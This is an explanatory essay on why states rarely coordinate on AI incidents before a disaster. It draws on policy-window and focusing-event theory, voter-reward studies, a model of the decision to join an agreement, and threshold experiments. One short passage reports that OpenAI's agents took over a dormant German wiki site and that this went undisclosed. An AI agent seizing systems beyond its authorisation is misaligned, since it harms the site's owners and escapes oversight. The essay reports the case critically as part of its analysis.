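# Why governments wait for a disaster before responding jointly to AI incidents

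## What is a coordinated response, and what makes a disaster salient?

A coordinated response to an AI incident is action that several states take together because of that incident. It can range from a shared warning to a treaty. Many researchers expect little coordination until a disaster has happened. They can point to precedents such as the nuclear safety conventions that followed Chernobyl, although other disasters, some far deadlier, led to much less coordination.

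The financial crisis of 2007–08 wiped out more than $2 trillion in asset value, caused bank failures, and froze credit in every major economy at once. Central banks and finance ministries in the United States and Europe coordinated emergency lending, the G20 became the main forum for economic policy, and governments created the Financial Stability Board to oversee the financial system as a whole. COVID-19 killed more than 7 million people by official counts, and estimates of excess deaths range from 19.2 to 36.3 million. The World Health Organization (WHO) declared an international emergency in January 2020, but governments mostly acted separately. Chatham House, a London policy institute that compared the two crises for lessons on AI, concludes that no adequate mechanism for international coordination functioned during the pandemic.

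The pandemic killed far more people, yet it drew the weaker joint response. One pair of cases cannot establish a rule, but it shows that the amount of harm does not by itself determine what governments do together.

### Incidents, hazards and near misses

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, published definitions of AI incidents in May 2024. Experts and officials had discussed them for more than 18 months, according to the OECD's *Name it to tame it*. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) describes an AI incident as one or more events in which an AI system causes harm, whether directly or indirectly, through its development, its use or a malfunction. Harm includes injury to people's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights or of laws that protect basic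 rights, and damage to property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident but has not done so.

The OECD also grades incidents by severity. A serious incident involves, for example, a death or an irreversible disruption of infrastructure. An AI disaster is a serious incident that disrupts the functioning of a community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope with its own resources. Because this definition depends on effects on a society, an event can receive weeks of heavy news coverage without being a disaster in the OECD's sense.

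A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, and the main sources classify it differently. Perset and Aranda place near misses under hazards. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) later proposed a reporting form with five grades of severity, from hazard to disaster, none of which is reserved for near misses. A model that almost shut down a hospital would therefore be in the same class as a design flaw that nobody has yet triggered. The AI Incident Database, a public archive run by a non-profit group, lists harms and near harms together. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) prefer to test separately whether a closely averted incident has revealed a way of failing that affects other systems or other countries. Their test flagged a database exposure on a platform for AI agents,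 where the damage was slight but could have been severe if someone had exploited the flaw.

The classification determines who has to report to whom. Gomez and colleagues find that under the European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, the duty to report mostly begins only after harm has occurred. On their reading of SB 53, the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) becomes reportable only once it has injured someone or damaged property. In civil aviation, by contrast, international rules require investigators to examine near misses, without assigning blame. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), a review of nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries, treats the degree to which a risk has materialised as one of seven basic choices in building such a system.

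Governments cannot respond jointly to an incident they have not heard of, and companies can also choose whether to disclose one when the law does not address it. The Standard's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* (2026) reports that OpenAI knew in 2026 that its agents had taken over a dormant German wiki site, but did not disclose it on the grounds that it was not a security incident. OpenAI has since promised criteria for reporting unauthorised behaviour that falls short of a breach.

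We should also settle early whether a near miss counts as a disaster, because the answer affects how we read the evidence. If states act together after a near miss, they have acted before serious harm, which is evidence against the idea that they need a disaster. But anyone who counts the near miss as a kind of disaster will read the same case as support.

### The ladder of responses

Joint responses differ greatly in what they demand. The table arranges seven of them roughly by cost.

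| Step | Who can take it | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|
| Notification: one state warns others | A company or national regulator alerts its government, which tells other governments or an international secretariat | Staff time and some embarrassment |
| Shared analysis: several states examine the evidence | Technical agencies, AI safety institutes, international bodies | Access to company secrets and sometimes to intelligence |
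| Technical help | States and companies with skilled staff to spare | Money, and specialists diverted from work at home |
| Joint statement | Foreign ministries, heads of government, groups such as the G7 | Little money, but bargaining over words and friction with any state the text criticises |
| Joint attribution: several states name the same cause or culprit | Governments, on the advice of technical and intelligence agencies | Exposed sources, possible retaliation, lost credibility if the finding is wrong |
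| Sanctions | The UN Security Council, the European Union, or national governments in parallel | Lost trade, enforcement work, retaliation |
| Binding agreement | States, by signature and usually ratification | Years of negotiation and lasting limits on a government and its companies |

Officials can manage the first three steps largely on their own authority if they have been given a channel and permission to use it. Health and nuclear safety show what such preparation involves. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) points to the International Health Regulations, which require states to pass on certain warnings within a fixed time, and to the International Atomic Energy Agency's standard vocabulary for classifying accidents, which means governments don't have to argue about terms during an accident.

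A joint statement or any stronger response requires political leaders to commit themselves, and more actors can block the stronger responses. Security Council sanctions need nine of fifteen votes and no veto from any of the five permanent members, while European Union sanctions need the agreement of all member governments. A treaty can fail in a single legislature. AI also poses a particular problem of attribution, because the cause might be a hostile government, a criminal, a careless developer or unintended model behaviour, and each would call for a different response.

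States can skip levels of coordination, and most events never bring them near the highest. In May 2017 the WannaCry ransomware infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. Private companies and Britain's new National Cyber Security Centre led the first response, and much of the information sharing was informal. By that evening an independent researcher had stopped the spread by buying a domain name. Governments later attributed the attack to a group linked to North Korea. Chatham House nevertheless judges that WannaCry produced minimal international governance, because no institution had the jurisdiction or preparation to build on the response.

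Several governments may also react to the same event without coordinating. After an update to Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, users generated sexualised images of real women and minors, by one estimate 6,700 an hour. Malaysia and Indonesia blocked the chatbot and Britain's media regulator opened an investigation, TIME reported. These were separate national measures, but Gomez and colleagues placed the episode in the top category of their scheme, for incidents that require international coordination. The lower categories cover incidents that merit an alert or an offer of help, and those that other states can ignore.

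### Salience and severity

Salience is the amount of attention an event attracts, as distinct from severity, which is the amount of harm it does. The oil tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground off Alaska in 1989. *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (Birkland, 2019) argues that the spill was shocking because live pictures showed oiled animals in a famous wilderness, and that a spill in an already industrialised area might have been seen as one more in a long series of harms to the environment. Attention depended on the setting and the television pictures as well as the amount of oil spilled.

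Harm can also build up without any such moment. By OpenAI's figures, about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or some 500,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Gomez and colleagues call this a standing condition, a harm that continues across a large population with no clear beginning or end. The figure does not separate people whom the chatbot made worse from people who were already ill, and no one can tell which is which from a single conversation. Still, an accident that hurt even a hundredth as many people in one afternoon would very likely lead the news around the world, while reporters have no particular day on which to write about a standing condition.

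Attention does not guarantee action either. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) notes that school shootings in the United States regularly dominate the political agenda but seldom change policy, partly because rival groups rush to fill the debate with their own accounts of the problem.

Comparing salience with severity is harder for AI than for oil spills. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, the largest intergovernmental effort to track such events, takes its cases from news reports, so its totals follow press attention at least as closely as harm. The OECD observes that coverage of incidents has grown but has shrunk as a share of all AI news. Its *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the reports into 14 themes and finds that attention to some is growing, attention to others is fading, and attention to the rest comes and goes.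 Even a perfect count of incidents would not show how often AI systems fail relative to their use. Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, points out that if reported harms double in a year, the systems may be failing more often or people may be using them twice as much, and nobody can tell which without a measure of use.

Three terms describe events that do get governments' attention. Birkland (1997) defined a focusing event as one that is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or reveals that harm is possible, affects an identifiable place or group, and becomes known to the public and policymakers at almost the same time. A warning shot is an event short of global catastrophe that makes a larger future danger credible. Writers on AI, including Mengesha, often use the two terms interchangeably, though a focusing event need not suggest a larger danger. The political scientist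 John Kingdon used the term "policy window" for a short period in which a recognised problem, a ready solution and favourable politics coincide.

Birkland's definition can include near misses, since an event that only reveals possible harm can qualify. It fits pandemics less well. DeLeo and colleagues, including Birkland, concluded that COVID-19 was not a classic focusing event because it was not sudden, experts had expected it, and it did not strike one definable place. It still profoundly affected what the US Congress and the press discussed. Chatham House uses the term more loosely and treats the pandemic as a global shock that should have produced cooperation but did not. COVID-19 is a leading example of the limits of focusing events under this broader definition, but it provides little evidence about what they can do under Birkland's narrower one.

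### Three versions of the claim

"Governments wait for a disaster" can mean at least three things, and a case that refutes one of them may leave the others standing.

The strongest reading is that states will not respond jointly without a disaster. Chatham House comes close to this for AI when it writes that a significant disruption "will likely be required" to break the present deadlock. Mengesha reports a similar but weaker expectation among researchers, which a near miss would also satisfy, and argues for building the capacity to coordinate beforehand. A binding agreement on a danger that had not yet done serious harm would refute the strongest reading as a general rule. Some misfortune preceded almost every treaty, so the test is whether a particular event prompted the negotiators to act, and whether the harm had already happened by then.

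Few people defend the unqualified claim that a bad enough disaster is sufficient for a joint response, and COVID-19 is a serious problem for it. Chatham House offers a qualified version, arguing that lasting reform is most likely after events that people can frame clearly, that hurt all the major powers equally, that fall in fields where technical experts already have standing, and that existing institutions are equipped to handle. The list is plausible, but it rests mainly on three cases, which Chatham House chose for their variety and whose outcomes it knew when it drew up the list. Cases from outside that group are a better test.

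The most modest reading is that a disaster only speeds up what people had already prepared. Birkland holds that focusing events can break deadlocks or accelerate existing trends but do not create new policies by themselves. The financial crisis fits this reading well, since the Financial Stability Board grew out of the older Financial Stability Forum and the central banks already had most of the tools they used. A joint response built from nothing after a disaster would be evidence against this reading.

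Two problems of evidence affect all three versions. First, Birkland concedes that no one can know how much attention an event will command until its effects have played out. That makes it easy to label an event "focusing" because a response followed, and then to credit the response to the focusing event. Second, it is hard to tell afterwards whether a disaster broke a deadlock or sped up a trend. The *Exxon Valdez* spill ended a long stalemate in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. The spill may have been necessary to end the stalemate, or it may only have hastened a bill that would have passed a few years later anyway. Deciding which is true requires evidence of what proposals the negotiators were considering before the disaster and whether they were making progress.

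## Why do governments rarely act before harm is visible?

Experts often know about a danger for years before a government acts on it. In January 2005 California's water department published a paper on the state's flood crisis, and experts were describing the Central Valley's levees as a "ticking time bomb". Large-scale work began only after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans that August. In 2006 Californians voted by 64% to borrow $4.1 billion for flood control, and the supporters' argument on the ballot cited Katrina. Healy and Malhotra note in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009) that the measure won 67% of the vote in Los Angeles County, which most of the spending would not directly help. Katrina had made Californians care more about their levees without changing the levees' condition. Political scientists have several explanations for why it takes a disaster to prompt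 action.

### Problems, solutions and politics

John Kingdon set out the idea of the policy window in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), which is based on interviews with people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington. A window opens when someone has the chance to join three streams of activity that run mostly independently. In the problem stream, statistics, complaints about an existing programme or an accident lead people to see a condition as a problem that government should deal with. In the policy stream, officials and outside specialists draft proposals, most of which never find a sponsor. In the politics stream, elections, new appointments and shifts in the public mood change what leaders are willing to do.

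This explains how a well-known danger can go unaddressed. In California, engineers had identified the problem with the levees and knew how to repair them, but politicians had no strong reason to ask voters for billions of dollars until Katrina. In other cases, an accident makes leaders eager to act, but nobody has a workable proposal. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) write that many opportunities to act arise, but most pass before anyone can use them. They stress that specialists may have to prepare solutions before policymakers take any interest, because attention often moves to another problem before anyone can consider the options from scratch.

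In Kingdon's theory, a disaster is one of several things that can open a policy window. Commons Library's *Assessing and opening policy windows* lists a change of government, a change in the national mood and a new way of defining an old problem among his reasons, and some windows open at predictable times. A newly elected leader with a ready plan could therefore act on a danger that has not yet hurt anyone, so the theory does not support the claim that a disaster is necessary. Windows, like focusing events, are easiest to recognise in hindsight.

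### Why attention comes in bursts

Baumgartner and Jones observe that most issues in American politics follow a routine most of the time, but short bursts of dramatic change still occur regularly. They call this pattern punctuated equilibrium and trace it to the limits of attention.

*A Model of Choice for Public Policy* (Jones and Baumgartner, 2005) argues that attention is scarcer than information in politics. Interest groups, think tanks and government agencies constantly send Congress reports, partly because a group that stayed silent would leave its competitors unopposed. The difficulty is deciding which reports matter. Policymakers had plenty of information about problems at Abu Ghraib, the prison in Iraq where American soldiers abused detainees, but they treated it as irrelevant to the occupation until the news media published the photographs.

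Jones and Baumgartner compare actual governments with an ideal policymaker who combines all the available evidence into one index:

L = w₁I₁ + w₂I₂ + … + wₖIₖ + error

Each I is an indicator of how things stand, such as an accident rate or a count of complaints. Each w is the weight the policymaker gives that indicator, based on its relevance and reliability. The policymaker then adjusts policy in line with L. If there are enough indicators, and no weight is much larger than the rest, the central limit theorem implies that policy changes will follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with many moderate adjustments and almost no enormous ones.

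Jones and Baumgartner plotted the annual percentage changes in US federal spending categories from 1947 to 2003, adjusted for inflation. The typical category grew by about 4% a year. The distribution had more tiny changes, fewer moderate ones and more very large ones than a bell curve would. Other researchers have found the same pattern in British and German national budgets, Danish local budgets and the spending of Texas school districts.

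Limited attention could produce this delay, as an invented example shows. Suppose a regulator should give five indicators a weight of one fifth each, and one of them, the number of near misses, worsens by 10 points a year while the others stay level. An ideal regulator tightens the rules by 2 points every year, or 10 points over five years. A real regulator with too much to read ignores near misses for four years and does nothing. After a disaster in the fifth year, people ask only about near misses, and the regulator tightens the rules by 50 points at once. It has under-reacted for four years and over-reacted in the fifth, although the evidence was available throughout. Gupta (2016) attributes both errors to people having more information than they can process.

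The budget figures are weaker evidence for this explanation than they appear. Jones and Baumgartner had to pool different kinds of spending because each series was short, and mixing stable programmes with volatile ones produces extreme values even if each programme follows a bell curve. A distribution also can't show what set off any particular burst. In *Why are policy agendas punctuated*, Walgrave and Vliegenthart used more direct evidence, comparing parliamentary questions with media coverage in Belgium in the 1990s. They found that two things contributed independently to the bursts: institutional friction, meaning rules and procedures that slow any response, and cascades, in which politicians and journalists take up an issue because others have. Limited attention is therefore probably one cause among several.

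### Who makes use of the event

Whether a disaster leads to a new law depends on who is ready to use it. Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, found that most of the natural disasters and industrial accidents he examined changed which issues dominated debate in their field, and that such events could also mobilise interest groups. Groups that want change present the accident as proof of a general failure, while groups that benefit from existing policy argue that it was a freak event or that the damage is under control.

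The political contest that follows a disaster depends on the kind of disaster. Birkland's *After Disaster* compares earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. A community of seismologists and engineers used each large earthquake to argue for stronger buildings and better research. Hurricanes had no comparable group, and Congress talked mostly about relief. After an oil spill, well-organised environmental groups faced a well-organised industry, and pictures of oiled animals helped the environmentalists. Nuclear power also had strong organisations on both sides, but radiation is invisible, so after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island the two sides could argue about whether the accident showed that reactors were dangerous or that the safety systems worked.

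AI resembles nuclear power more than hurricanes in this respect. Researchers and campaigners who want stricter rules are already organised, as are the AI companies, and many AI failures cause no visible damage. We should expect people to argue about what any serious AI incident means, even if nobody disputes that it happened.

### What voters reward

Elected officials have a further reason to wait, which Healy and Malhotra measured. For American counties, they combined the results of the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with records of federal spending on natural disasters and estimates of the damage. They separated relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, from preparedness, such as flood control and earthquake planning. They then estimated how spending in the three years before an election affected each county's vote for the president's party, controlling for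 damage, the party's previous result in that county, lasting differences between counties, and national conditions in each election.

Raising disaster relief from $1 to $10 per person in a county increased the vote share of the president's party by about 0.77 percentage points, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000 of relief. The estimated effect of preparedness spending on vote share was slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Federal spending fits these incentives. Between 1985 and 2004, the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on disaster relief and $195 million a year on preparedness.

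Preparedness was still very good value. Healy and Malhotra estimated that spending 1% more on it over two election cycles reduced damage in the next cycle by about 0.105%. Damage averaged $47 billion a cycle, so the reduction was worth $49.4 million, while the extra spending cost $6.7 million. Each dollar saved about $7.37 in that one cycle. Because flood defences keep working for longer than that, Healy and Malhotra also counted later savings, assuming a 4% annual interest rate and 6% annual wear, which raised the estimate to about $15 per dollar.

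The $15 figure deserves some caution. The standard error that Healy and Malhotra report implies a wide 95% range for the one-cycle saving, roughly $1.60 to $13. They also warn that the figure is an average. Governments probably fund the most urgent projects first, so the next dollar would save less. But even the bottom of the range is above a dollar, and current spending would look sensible only if the saving were far below their estimate.

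Voters may fail to reward prevention because they respond mainly to money paid directly to individuals. This explanation fit the evidence best, since relief paid to individuals won votes and collective relief, such as clearing debris, did not. However, only 0.4% of preparedness spending went to individuals, too little to show whether voters would have rewarded more of it. Spending in the final year before an election had about the same effect as spending over three years, which counts against the idea that voters care only about recent spending. Projects that began and ended within one presidential term won no votes, which counts against the idea that voters can't tell which president deserves the credit. Very large projects, which people should find easier to notice, won no votes either.

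Gasper and Reeves (2011) found that in elections for president and governor from 1970 to 2006, voters punished incumbents for severe weather damage, which no politician controls, but responded far more strongly to what officials did about it. This suggests that voters can tell bad luck from bad government. It does little to encourage prevention, since the actions in question were responses to storms that had already struck.

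There are signs that governments can make preparedness popular. In the late 1990s, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) ran a programme called Project Impact, which gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million to plan for disasters with local businesses. The change in the Democratic vote between 1996 and 2000 was 1.9% higher in participating counties than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra consider this only suggestive, because the counties may have differed in other ways. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the government also spent heavily on airport security, a form of prevention that passengers saw every time they flew. But this spending followed a disaster, and Healy and Malhotra suspect that the government may have overdone it.

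### Opponents, vetoes and false alarms

Prevention usually places a heavy burden on a few people and gives many others a small benefit. The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have little to gain. A rule that delayed the release of new AI models would cost a handful of companies a lot of money, while each member of the public would gain only a slightly lower chance of harm. The companies therefore have a strong reason to hire lobbyists, and almost nobody else does. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), the Chatham House comparison of past crises, lists industry pressure, along with fear of an American backlash and a wish for growth, among the reasons the European Union has moved away from safety and towards competitiveness.

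A disaster changes this balance because it produces identifiable victims. People who have lost a relative or a home have as much at stake as any company, and they can tell a legislature what happened to them, which people who might be harmed in ten years cannot do.

Opponents also have the advantage that a law must pass several veto points, or stages at which it can be blocked. An American bill normally has to get through committees and both chambers of Congress, win the votes of 60 of 100 senators to end debate, and avoid or survive a presidential veto. The political scientist George Tsebelis argued that policy becomes harder to change as more actors must agree and as their preferences move further apart. An international agreement has to get through this kind of process in several countries and also overcome free-riding and rivalry between them.

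Wilkinson and colleagues write that crises "weaken vetoes". A disaster can make using a veto point politically riskier, although every veto point remains legally in place. A senator who blocks an obscure safety bill in a quiet year will probably never hear about it again, but one who blocks the same bill a week after a fatal accident will have to explain the decision on television. Wilkinson and colleagues do not measure the effect, and it clearly varies. The *Exxon Valdez* spill ended a stalemate in Congress, while repeated school shootings have seldom done so. Jones and Baumgartner add that institutional obstacles make policy more prone to bursts, because pressure builds up behind them and produces a larger change when they give way.

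When officials act on a threat and nothing happens, people see the downsides of the precaution but not the disaster it may have prevented, so a successful warning can look the same as a false one. In 1976 the US government vaccinated more than 40 million people against a swine flu that never became a pandemic. It halted the campaign after reports that some recipients had developed Guillain–Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis, and the director of the Centers for Disease Control lost his job.

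Suppose that missing a real danger would do ten times as much damage as a false alarm. The public would then be better off with a warning whenever the probability of the danger was above 1 in 11, or about 9%. But an official whose career would suffer equally from either mistake will wait until the danger is more likely than not. After a disaster, missing a second danger would hurt the official's career much more than a false alarm would. Officials then warn much more readily, perhaps too readily, which is another way that under-reaction can lead to over-reaction.

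Governments may also lack the evidence to justify a warning. According to Wilkinson and colleagues, private companies control most of the relevant data on what AI systems can do and how they fail. Jones and Baumgartner argue that political information is abundant, but their argument depends on competitors supplying whatever one group withholds. Although rival companies and campaigners can tell a legislator a lot about AI in general, they cannot supply another company's internal test results, so a failure that a company keeps quiet may stay hidden.

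After a visible disaster, the company can no longer choose whether the public learns that something went wrong. The disaster reveals much less about the cause, so investigators may still need the company's logs and engineers, and the company has the most reason to be guarded when they ask.

### How long attention lasts

The main objection to relying on disasters is that attention fades, often before any law passes. Birkland's finding about agendas covers only what people discuss.

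Healy and Malhotra's records include thousands of ordinary floods and storms, so they allow a broader test than any list of famous disasters. When damage in a county rose by 1%, federal relief there rose by about 0.07%, but preparedness spending did not change significantly. Healy and Malhotra looked for a response only within the same three years, so they could have missed later projects. Still, their results suggest that the usual disaster brings money for repairs and little for prevention. They conclude that only highly salient disasters such as Katrina can shift policy towards preparedness.

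Even after a disaster, public concern may fade quickly. In late 2006, 30% of New Orleans residents named repairing the levees, pumps and floodwalls as one of the two top priorities for rebuilding the city. By mid-2008, about three years after the city flooded, only 2% of its voters named flood protection as their top concern. The first survey let people choose two priorities and the second counted only one, so the true fall was probably smaller, though still notable.

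Nobody has established how long a policy window normally stays open, but Kingdon's theory offers reasons why one closes. The crisis may have passed, a key official may have left, or no single proposal may have won enough support. A window may also close because people believe the government has fixed the problem, so a weak law passed quickly can use up the attention that a stronger one would have needed.

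Fading attention does less damage when governments make commitments that outlast it. Congress appropriated $3.6 billion for levees and other flood control after Katrina, and California's bonds raised money that did not depend on voters still thinking about New Orleans. But money and legal authority do not guarantee that the work will be finished. After Hurricane Betsy hit New Orleans in 1965, the federal government expanded its programme to improve the city's levees. The planned completion date slipped from 1978 to 1991 and then to 2008, and the levees were still unfinished when Katrina struck.

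## Why is joint action by several states harder still?

California's levee repairs protected Californians whatever other governments did. But if a country restricts dangerous AI research, a company abroad may continue the same work and cause an accident that crosses borders. The country would then have given up the research without protecting anyone. Each government therefore has to guess what the others will do, which adds to the reasons it already has for not acting at home.

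### A model of the decision to join

Suppose that N states share a danger and can remove it only if every one of them joins an agreement. Joining costs a state c. Without the agreement, a disaster happens with probability p and costs that state L. The state thinks that each of the others will join with probability r, and that they decide independently, so the chance that all of them join is r multiplied by itself N − 1 times. Joining is worthwhile if

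r^(N−1) × p × L > c

With five states, c = 2, L = 100 and p = 0.1, each state's expected loss is 10 and joining costs 2, so all five would be better off if they all joined. But if a state thinks each of the others is 60% likely to join, the chance that all four do is only about 13%. Its expected gain from joining is then about 1.3, less than the cost of 2, so it stays out. If it thinks each of the others is 90% likely to join, its expected gain is about 6.6 and it joins, although the danger is no greater.

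The table shows how the expected gain changes with the state's confidence in the other states and with its estimate of the danger. The state joins where the expected gain is above 2.

| Chance that each other state joins (r) | Chance that all four join | Gain if p = 0.1 | Gain if p = 0.2 | Gain if disaster is certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.8% | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.6 | 13% | 1.3 | 2.6 | 13.0 |
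| 0.9 | 66% | 6.6 | 13.1 | 65.6 |

A public disaster can raise both p and r, because each government takes the danger more seriously and can see that the others have watched the same event and face the same questions at home. A secret warning, such as an intelligence report or a company's confidential test result, may raise only p. At r = 0.6, the state is already close to joining, and a warning that doubles p is enough to make it join. At r = 0.3, the state stays out even if it is certain that the disaster is coming. Joint action is harder still in larger groups. With ten states instead of five and r = 0.6, even certainty of disaster brings an expected gain of only about 1.

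The value of r is partly self-fulfilling, since the other states are making the same guess. Each of the five does best by doing what it expects the rest to do, so all joining and all staying out are both Nash equilibria, meaning that no state can do better by changing its own choice alone. A disaster that everyone sees can move the states from staying out to joining. A summit, a joint scientific finding or a large state's willingness to make a sacrifice by moving first might also do it. But a disaster doesn't necessarily raise r. If governments respond by closing borders and hoarding supplies, each may conclude that the others will look after themselves.

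Some of what the model leaves out makes cooperation easier. States don't decide independently. If the other four in the example always acted together, a 60% chance that they joined would give an expected gain of 6, and the fifth state would join. Many treaties also take effect only after enough states have ratified them. If a state has no obligations until all five have joined, it risks little by signing early, and its confidence in the others matters much less. This protects a state from being the only one to join, but not from a partner that signs and then cheats.

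The model also omits factors that make cooperation harder. It assumes that every state is needed, which rules out free-riding. If any four of the five were enough, a state's decision would matter only if exactly three of the others joined. At r = 0.9, its expected gain from joining would be about 2.9 and it would still join, but at r = 0.95 the gain would fall to about 1.7 and it would stay out. Confidence in the others, which made cooperation possible when every state was needed, would now give each state a reason not to join. Rival states may also care about their relative position. A government that fears falling behind a competitor will count that fear as part of c, even if the agreement would make both countries safer.

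### Evidence from laboratory groups

Economists and psychologists have tested this kind of problem with volunteers playing for real money. In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (2008), Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues put students in groups of six and gave them €40 each. In each of ten rounds, a student could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common account. Students kept whatever money they had left if their group reached €120, but risked losing all of it if the group fell short.

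With a 90% risk of loss, five of ten groups reached the target, and the others narrowly missed it. With a 50% risk, one of ten groups succeeded, and with a 10% risk, none did. The incentives explain much of this. A student who paid a fair share of €20 and whose group succeeded went home with €20. A student in a group that paid nothing would keep an average of €4 at 90% risk, €20 at 50% and €36 at 10%, so at 10% risk students did better on average if their group paid nothing. But half the groups failed even at 90% risk, when reaching the target was clearly worth the money.

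In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), Barrett and Dannenberg examined what happens when people don't know where the danger begins. They put 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in groups of ten. Each student had €11 to spend on poker chips, ten at €0.10 and ten at €1, and another €20 that they could not spend but could lose. Every chip bought paid each member of the group €0.05. In the basic version, each student lost €15 unless the group bought at least 150 chips. Before buying, the students proposed a target for the group and pledged an individual contribution, but neither was binding.

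In the basic version, eight of ten groups avoided the loss. In another version, the students knew the threshold but not the size of the loss, which a spinning wheel set between €10 and €20 after they had bought their chips. All ten of these groups avoided the loss. The remaining 20 groups knew only that the threshold lay between 100 and 200 chips, and all of them suffered the loss. Sixteen had bought too few chips to have any chance of avoiding it, and the other four had a chance of 20% or less.

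When the threshold is known, each person's contribution can decide whether the group reaches it. If nine students buy 15 chips each, the tenth can save €15 by spending €6 on the last 15. When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, an extra €1 chip lowers the group's risk by at most one percentage point. That is worth about €2 to the whole group but only €0.20 to the student who buys it, so each student does better by leaving the purchase to others, even though everyone would gain if they all bought.

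Talking did not solve this. Students who did not know the threshold proposed higher targets than those who did, about 166 chips on average against 150, but then bought only half as many. Roughly four in five bought fewer than they had pledged. Where the students knew the threshold, 98% bought at least what they had pledged. The two failures in the basic version each came from a single student who bought far fewer, so an arrangement that needs everybody can fail because of one defector, even if trust is otherwise high.

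Later experiments tested how much uncertainty a group can face and still succeed. Barrett and Dannenberg's *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* tested narrower ranges around the same 150 chips. No group succeeded when the threshold lay between 140 and 160, but 40% did when it lay between 145 and 155. In Hurlstone, White and Newell's *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (2025), the warning came halfway through a ten-round game, which is closer to how governments learn about a danger. The 240 players, recruited at the University of Western Australia, knew at first only that the threshold lay between $0 and $240. After five rounds, some groups learned that it lay between $84 and $156, and others between $108 and $132.

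Of the groups without a warning, 30% paid enough to reach a threshold of $120, compared with 40% of those with the vague warning and 70% of those with the precise one. When players knew the threshold from the start, 90% of groups did. Hurlstone and colleagues had only ten groups in each version, and the difference between 30% and 70% was not statistically significant, but the precise warning clearly raised the amount groups paid. Only two of the ten groups with the precise warning reached $132, the amount that would have guaranteed their safety.

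None of these groups had to suffer a disaster before they cooperated. In the successful ones, everyone understood the danger in the same way and knew where the threshold was. AI may lack a clear threshold, because nobody can say at what level of capability people would lose control of a system. The Magdeburg results suggest that uncertainty about that level could harm negotiations more than uncertainty about how bad the loss would be. Governments could set a threshold themselves, such as a limit on the computing power used to train a model. But Barrett and Dannenberg note that climate negotiators wanted science to set their threshold because one chosen by politicians would not be credible. The same doubt would apply to a limit on computing power that any later government could renegotiate.

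### What students can tell us about states

Because the experimenters changed one thing at a time, the results are good evidence that uncertainty about a threshold can stop people from cooperating when they otherwise would, but they can't be used to predict how often governments will cooperate. The students played for a few euros or dollars under rules that the experimenters enforced, and no player could hide a contribution or gain an advantage from another's loss. A head of government, by contrast, has to persuade a legislature and several industries, and may be out of office before the danger arrives.

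Most of the players were also equals, unlike states. Hurlstone and colleagues describe an experiment by Tavoni and colleagues in which the software made three of six players pay the maximum for the first three rounds and the other three pay nothing. The three who had kept their money continued to pay much less once they could choose. Letting the players make pledges greatly improved the chance of success, because the richer ones could signal that they would make up the difference. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* also reports that communication helped, even in culturally mixed groups, but had no effect on people determined to free-ride.

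The experiments may underestimate how well states can cooperate, as well as overestimate it, because states have tools that the students lacked. They can inspect one another, pay reluctant partners to join, and punish those who stay out. Barrett and Dannenberg cite the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 agreement to protect the ozone layer, which restricted trade with countries outside it. If losing that trade costs more than free-riding saves, a country will want to join as long as it expects the others to. Using the same approach for AI would require restricting trade in something that outsiders badly want, and advanced chips are the obvious candidate.

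### Four barriers for AI

Wilkinson and colleagues, writing in March 2026, describe four barriers that they think make binding agreement on AI close to impossible at present.

Rivalry between the United States and China makes joint action less attractive to both and lowers each side's confidence in the other. Both governments hope that very advanced AI will bring an advantage no rival can match, so each sees much to lose from restraint. The United States sees no reason to constrain its companies by treaty when it could regulate them at home. According to Wilkinson and colleagues, China cannot accept inspections that would expose confidential model weights and training methods to outsiders. Without inspections, each government has to trust what the other says. Wilkinson and colleagues wrote before Washington announced a US–China channel for AI incidents in September 2026, but a channel for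 warnings does not resolve either country's objection.

Many other countries also have reason to hold back. They depend on American or Chinese companies for models, chips and investment, and worry more about losing access to them than about weak rules.

International institutions could raise confidence by checking who complies, but they have little power to do so. The United Nations now has a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on how to govern it. Wilkinson and colleagues argue that the UN lacks the technical staff to keep up and generally cannot override governments that disagree. They add that spending cuts and American withdrawals from international bodies have weakened it further. Participation is also uneven. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (Chesterman, 2026) cites a 2024 UN estimate that only the G7 members belonged to all seven of the most important AI initiatives, while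 about a hundred states belonged to none.

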